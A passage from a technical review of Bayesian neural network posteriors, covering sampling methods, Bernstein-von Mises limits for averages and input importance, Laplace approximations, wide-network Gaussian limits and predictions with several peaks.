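HMC that needs this much computation is a research tool. A common way to reduce the computation is to run many short, independent chains. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) sampled ResNet-20 posteriors on CIFAR-10 with 8 to 16 independent runs of a small-batch sampler, keeping one network from each. The paper used about 30 million epochs in total for all its posteriors, half as many as HMC used for one. Independent runs avoid correlated draws, but their starting points still influence which regions they reach.

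Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, start each chain at a separately trained network and replace HMC with a particle that moves at constant speed. The gradient and a little noise change only the particle's direction. HMC must take shorter steps in higher dimensions to keep its acceptance rate up. They avoid this by dropping the acceptance step and allowing a small bias, which they control by tuning the step size until the energy error is small. Each chain takes 60,000 steps with two gradient evaluations per step, or 120,000 evaluations. The No-U-Turn Sampler, the HMC variant used on the small regression networks, needed up to about 1.1 million.

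That method still uses the full data set at every step. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted it to small batches, using the randomness of the batches in place of the added noise. They proved that this biases the samples when the batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and corrected the bias by rescaling each weight according to its noise. They also rejected any step whose energy error was above the 98th percentile of recent errors; without this check, performance collapsed.

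The table compares the two samplers with ensembles of trained networks. The scores are again average log densities at the test labels.

| Network and data | Weights | Ensemble | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 61,706 | −0.227 | −0.216 |
| Attention network, film reviews | 106,190 | −0.507 | −0.491 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (small batches) | 11.2 million | −0.303 | −0.260 |
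| Vision transformer, Imagenette (small batches) | 22 million | −0.986 | −0.771 |

On the ResNet-18, the new method only matched an older small-batch sampler with a cyclical step size, which scored −0.258. The new method's gains over ensembles are consistent and show that averaging over draws near each trained network improves predictions, but an inaccurate sample of the posterior can also improve them.

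The bias was visible in a test on a known distribution, a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal widths. With correlated gradient noise, the corrected small-batch sampler had a squared bias of 0.055, compared with 0.0001 for the full-data version. For a Gaussian centred at zero, 0.055 means an error of about a third in the variance. A sampler with that much error on a known Gaussian cannot measure how closely a network's posterior resembles one.

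Sommer and Rügamer collect results for still larger models, including a convolutional network with 73 million weights and the language model Llama 3, in which the sampler varied 218 million of 8 billion weights. In Llama 3, sampling improved the detection of unfamiliar text but raised the loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40. They argue that sampling now takes about as long as training, but accept that nobody can guarantee convergence at this scale.

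In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026), independent chains on networks with about a million weights produced consistent distributions of the output at individual test points, which gives some reason for optimism about predictions. One explanation is that the predictions depend on only about as many quantities as there are training examples, far fewer than the number of weights. But according to the paper, a chain whose history looks flat can still be exponentially far from having explored the posterior.

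## Predictions and summary quantities that do become Gaussian

Swapping neurons, rescaling ReLU units and splitting a neuron's outgoing weights among copies of it all change the weights but not the network's function. Any quantity computed from the function stays the same under these changes, so its posterior can become Gaussian even when the posterior over the weights does not.

In the two-weight network y = a·b·x + noise, the weights stay spread along a hyperbola no matter how much data arrive, but the likelihood is exactly Gaussian in the slope u = ab. If the true slope is not zero, the prior density of u is continuous and positive there, so the Bernstein-von Mises theorem applies and the posterior of u approaches a Gaussian around the least-squares slope with variance σ²/n. If the true slope is zero, the posterior of u still approaches this Gaussian, but more slowly. The prior density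 of u is infinite at zero, but it grows only logarithmically as u approaches zero, so it is nearly constant across a window of width σ/√n. With standard Gaussian priors, σ² = 0.1 and an estimated slope of zero, the total variation distance between the posterior and the Gaussian is about 0.06 after 10,000 observations and 0.03 after a trillion.

Rügamer gives a more general result. If the posterior concentrates on weights that all compute the same function, the variance of the output at any input goes to zero, although the covariance of the weights may stay positive or diverge. This result does not determine the shape of the output's posterior.

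### Which quantities qualify

A *semiparametric* Bernstein-von Mises theorem concerns a single number Ψ(f) computed from an unknown function f, such as its average over the inputs. Suppose yᵢ = f₀(xᵢ) + εᵢ with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Write ⟨g, h⟩ for the average of g·h over the n inputs, and ‖g‖² for ⟨g, g⟩. The theorem has two main conditions:

- **Near-linearity.** Near the truth, Ψ(f) = Ψ(f₀) + ⟨ψ, f − f₀⟩ + r, where the remainder r is much smaller than 1/√n wherever the posterior concentrates.
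- **No bias from the prior.** Replacing f by the shifted function f_t = f − tψ/√n in the likelihood leaves the prior average of the likelihood almost unchanged.

The Gaussian follows in two steps. Let Ψ̂ be Ψ(f₀) plus the average of εᵢψ(xᵢ), and let ℓ(f) be the log-likelihood. Expanding the squares in ℓ gives, apart from the remainder,

t√n(Ψ(f) − Ψ̂) = ℓ(f_t) − ℓ(f) + ½t²‖ψ‖²

Exponentiating both sides and averaging over the posterior gives exp(½t²‖ψ‖²) multiplied by the ratio of the two prior averages in the no-bias condition. When that ratio tends to 1, the product tends to the moment generating function of a Gaussian with variance ‖ψ‖². *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems for reversible diffusions* (2025) uses a similar expansion for random processes in continuous time, so the argument is not limited to networks.

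The no-bias condition depends on the network class, because the shifted function must also be a network in that class and have nearly the same prior density.

A prediction at a single input does not qualify. To write f(x₁) as an average over n inputs, ψ must equal n at x₁ and zero elsewhere, so ‖ψ‖² = n and the limiting variance is infinite. *Factorial Multivariate Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) also finds, in a model built from decision trees, that the average effect of a treatment has a Gaussian limit but the effect at one fixed input does not. Credible bands for the effect at a fixed input need not have the right coverage.

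### Averages of a sparse ReLU network

Wang and Ročková (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, prove such theorems for deep ReLU networks. Their prior makes most of the weights exactly zero. Each nonzero weight below the output layer is uniform between −1 and 1, and the output layer is fully connected with standard Gaussian weights. The true function need not be a network, but it must be smooth, with roughly α derivatives, where α is less than the number of inputs p.

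The posterior of the average of f over the training inputs approaches a Gaussian with variance 1/n, centred at the mean of the labels. With 10,000 examples, its standard deviation is 0.01.

The proof fixes all the weights below the output layer, which leaves a linear regression with an intercept on the last hidden layer's outputs. The fitted values of a least-squares fit with an intercept average to the mean label, whatever the features are. Every setting of the lower weights therefore gives almost the same Gaussian for the average fitted value, and mixing over the settings barely changes it. The result is modest, since averaging the labels gives the same centre and width without a network.

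The mean square of f also has a Gaussian limit, with variance 4‖f₀‖²/n, but f₀ must be smoother. The remainder is ‖f − f₀‖², so the posterior must concentrate around f₀ faster than n^(−1/4). Wang and Ročková take the concentration rate from a theorem by Polson and Ročková in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning* (2018), and it is fast enough only if α > p/2. A function of ten inputs then needs more than five derivatives, and a function of a CIFAR image, with 3,072 inputs, needs more than 1,536. Even when this condition holds, convergence can be very slow. With α = 0.6p, the remainder relative to the posterior's width falls like n^(−0.045), ignoring logarithms, which is still 0.53 at a million examples.

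For a weighted average, such as the mean over one subgroup, the last hidden layer must be able to approximate the weighting function under every plausible setting of the deeper weights. Wang and Ročková give this condition but do not verify it.

Answering causal questions often requires such averages. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes a theorem by Yiu and colleagues for a corrected posterior of an average treatment effect. With the correction, the error in predicting outcomes and the error in predicting who receives treatment can each be well above 1/√n, as long as their product is much smaller than 1/√n. The theorem also requires bounded outcome residuals, treatment probabilities away from 0 and 1, and a limit on the complexity of the fitted functions.

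### How much one input matters

Liu (2019), in *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, studies the importance of input j, defined as the average over the data of the squared slope (∂f/∂xⱼ)². Because this quantity is never negative, an uncorrected credible interval would never include zero, so Liu subtracts a small estimated bias. The corrected posterior, multiplied by √n around its centre, approaches a Gaussian with variance

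4‖Hⱼf₀‖², where Hⱼ = DⱼᵀDⱼ

and Dⱼ is the operator that takes the derivative with respect to xⱼ.

For example, if f₀ is the linear function f₀(x) = βx and the inputs have mean square 1, its importance is β² and Hf₀ = βx, so the formula gives a standard deviation of 2β/√n. For β = 0.5 and 2,000 examples, this is 0.022, the same standard deviation we would get by squaring a Gaussian estimate of β.

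If β = 0, however, the limiting variance is zero. The posterior of β² is then a squared Gaussian, which is skewed, and its width shrinks like 1/n. The Gaussian limit therefore fails for inputs that have no effect, the ones a variable-selection method has to recognise.

Liu checked the theorem with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a two-layer network with 50 hidden units, Gaussian priors of variance 0.1 and no sparsity. The simulated functions depended on five of up to 200 inputs, and the sample size n ranged from 100 to 2,000. Over 20 simulations per setting, the posterior's standard deviation approached the theoretical one as n grew, and a measure of distance from a Gaussian fell into the range that Gaussian samples produce. Convergence was slower with more inputs.

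This is reasonable evidence about width and shape, and it suggests that sparsity may not be essential. It is weaker evidence about coverage, since a correct 95% interval can miss the truth in zero to three of 20 repetitions. In a separate comparison with 200 inputs and 500 examples, selecting variables by credible interval scored 0.92 on a combined measure of precision and recall, against 0.87 for the best of eight other methods, but good selection does not require a Gaussian posterior.

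### What ordinary training lacks

| | Theorem on averages | Theorem on importance | Usual image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | about n^(p/(2α+p)) | limited, each at most 1 in size | nearly all, often more than n |
| Network width | set by n and α, or by a prior | grows more slowly than √n | chosen for accuracy |
| Noise | Gaussian, variance 1 | Gaussian, known variance | random class labels |
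| True function | smooth | in the network class, or very close | unknown |

With 50,000 examples and α = 0.6p, the formula in the first row allows about 140 nonzero weights, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas ResNet-20 has 269,722. Wang and Ročková remove the need to know α by putting priors on the width and the number of nonzero weights, but these priors still favor small, sparse networks.

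Liu argues that popular networks satisfy the width condition because ImageNet has 14 million images and the networks have layers of about a thousand units. However, the networks in the ImageNet competition trained on about 1.28 million images, whose square root is about 1,130, and AlexNet has layers of 4,096 units. In Liu's simulations, √n was at most 45, and the networks had 50 hidden units. The condition limits how fast width can grow with n, so a single network cannot violate it, but the margin is small.

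Other work relaxes the sparsity assumption. Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, get nearly optimal concentration rates for ReLU networks with heavy-tailed priors, without selecting an architecture. According to *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (2024), earlier optimal rates for dense networks needed heavy-tailed priors, and none covered independent Gaussian priors, which correspond to weight decay. A concentration rate is necessary for the Gaussian limit but not sufficient.

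All of these limits concern the exact posterior. Plummer (2025), in *From Tail Universality to Bernstein—von Mises*, shows that variational approximations from one flexible family have the same limit if their total variation distance from the exact posterior is small enough.

### Gaussians on the last layer

Most practical methods obtain a Gaussian by replacing the network with a simpler model. The *last-layer Laplace approximation* trains a network as usual, freezes everything below the output layer and fits a Gaussian to the output weights alone. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) explains that freezing the features leaves a generalised linear model. Its loss is convex, and the hidden neurons can no longer be swapped or rescaled.

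Some of the earlier difficulties remain. ResNet-20 has 650 output weights, and adding the same numbers to every class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the likelihood is exactly flat in 65 directions and only the prior constrains them. With the remaining d = 585 directions and n = 50,000 images, d²/n is 6.8, which is far from the condition d²/n → 0 known to be enough for a Gaussian posterior in logistic regression.

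The approximation also leaves out all uncertainty about the features. To recover some of it, *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* fits a separate last-layer Gaussian to each member of an ensemble and adds the variation between members.

Features also change as data accumulate. In the molecule networks whose output weights grew more uncertain with more training data, Choi and colleagues found that the prediction error and the predicted uncertainty both fell. They explain this with the formula for the variance of a prediction from the networks' 64 features,

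Var(y) ≈ z₁²σ₁² + … + z₆₄²σ₆₄²

where zᵢ is a feature and σᵢ the standard deviation of its weight. Suppose there are two features. If z = (1, 1) and both weights have standard deviation 0.05, the prediction's standard deviation is 0.07. If training moves the features to (1, 0) and the weights' standard deviations to 0.01 and 1, the prediction's falls to 0.01, although the average σ has risen tenfold. In the trained networks, features did shift towards the weights with small σ. Penalties that discouraged the shift raised both the error and the uncertainty, but they also changed the size and sparsity of the features, so this is not a clean test of cause.

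Ordinary regression can produce the same widening. With uncorrelated features, noise variance 1 and a standard Gaussian prior, the posterior variance of weight i is 1/(n·sᵢ + 1), where sᵢ is the mean square of feature i. If n grows from 100 to 10,000 while training shrinks sᵢ from 1 to 0.0001, the weight's posterior standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.71. The theorem assumes that the features keep the same distribution as n grows, so it does not apply here. Choi and colleagues do not regard their result as a failure of the classical theory either.

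### Linearised networks

A Laplace approximation over all the weights must handle the flat directions directly. The Hessian may also have negative eigenvalues, so practitioners usually replace it with the *Gauss-Newton matrix*, as *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) describes. This matrix drops the network's second derivatives and has no negative eigenvalues. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), the plain approximation is known for severe underfitting, and its covariance depends on which of several equivalent weight settings it starts from.

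The *linearised* Laplace approximation keeps the same Gaussian and replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights. For squared error, this is exact Bayesian linear regression with the network's gradient at each example as the inputs. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) credits this equivalence to Khan and colleagues (2019). In a classifier, the scores before conversion to probabilities are then also Gaussian, according to *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025).

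The two-weight network shows why this helps. The example has 100 observations, σ² = 0.1, standard Gaussian priors and an estimated slope of 1. The table compares the predicted slopes for Gaussians fitted at two weight settings with slope 1.

| Method | Mean slope | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.00 | 0.032 |
| Gaussian at (1, 1), real network | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian at (2, ½), real network | 0.76 | 0.33 |
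| Either Gaussian, linearised network | 1.00 | 0.032 |

The Gaussian's long axis leaves the curved valley, so the real network's slope changes along it. But the linearised slope stays constant along that axis, so the Gaussian's width in that direction adds no spread to the linearised slope.

Linearising makes the predictions Gaussian by construction, but does not show whether the posterior has other modes with different predictions. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) states that the Gaussian form comes from truncating a Taylor expansion and that the true posterior may well be multimodal. It also centres the Gaussian at pretrained weights, which need not be a mode.

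### Infinitely wide networks

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, also covers the *neural network Gaussian process*, the limit of a Bayesian network as its layers become infinitely wide. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum over M hidden units. If the prior variance of the outgoing weights scales as 1/M, then by the central limit theorem the outputs at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian under the prior as M grows. In a linear network with one input, for example, the slope is a sum of M products of Gaussian weights. Its excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, is 6/M.

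With Gaussian noise, the posterior over functions is then exactly Gaussian at every sample size because the prior is Gaussian, as in linear regression with more weights than observations. The variance of the predictions depends on the prior and the inputs, but not on the labels.

Like the earlier result on the weights of wide networks, this limit holds as the width grows, not the number of examples. It also requires the 1/M scaling, because the prior variance of the function grows in proportion to the width if the prior variance of every weight stays fixed.

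### Predictions with several peaks

Fisher and Marzouk (2025) show in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* that the distribution of a single prediction can have several peaks. They studied ReLU regression networks with one hidden layer of M units and p inputs. They drew 200,000 candidate settings of the hidden weights from a Gaussian and used a uniform prior over them. For each candidate, the output layer is a Bayesian linear regression, so the predictive distribution is Gaussian. The full predictive distribution is a mixture of these Gaussians, each weighted by how well its candidate explains the training labels.

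The proof for averages uses the same kind of mixture, but one in which all the Gaussians nearly coincide. For a prediction at one input, different hidden weights can give Gaussians with different centres. An equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same standard deviation s has two peaks if their centres are more than 2s apart.

For 10, 100 and 1,000 inputs, Fisher and Marzouk varied n and M between half and twice the number of inputs and counted the candidates with a weight above one in a million.

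| Width and sample size | Candidates that count | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| M well above n | many | the output layer can fit the labels with almost any hidden weights |
| M close to n | often one, with 100 or 1,000 inputs | one candidate fits much better than the rest |
| M well below n | many | no candidate fits well, and many fit about equally |

With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the candidates counted at some sizes. With 100 inputs, most of the plotted predictions had several peaks. Single peaks appeared mainly where M was close to n. Reducing the noise variance a hundredfold did not change the pattern.

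Even 200,000 random draws cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, so they could miss a candidate that dominates. Fisher and Marzouk therefore constructed 1,000 settings of the hidden weights that fit the training data equally well but are not reordered or rescaled copies of one another. With 70 examples, 170 hidden units and 100 inputs, these settings gave distinct predictions and several peaks. Several peaks also appeared when M equalled n, so the single peaks in the first experiment were probably an artefact of random sampling.

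They conclude that approximations with a single peak are overconfident. The experiments support this for the discrete priors they used, but they acknowledge that a continuous prior could fill the gaps between the peaks. The prediction would then have one broad peak, and an approximation based on a single candidate would still be too narrow. Each Gaussian in the mixture is a last-layer posterior for one set of features, so a last-layer Laplace approximation leaves out the uncertainty from the spread between the Gaussians.

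The predictions from the constructed settings also did not sharpen when n, M and p grew in proportion. In the summary plot, which used n = 0.7p, their variance increased. Part of the reason is that the construction requires n ≤ p. With n = 0.7p, about 30% of a new random input's squared length lies in directions that no training input covers. The data do not constrain the hidden weights in those directions, and adding examples does not help if p grows just as fast. The theorem on averages avoids this by keeping p fixed as n grows.
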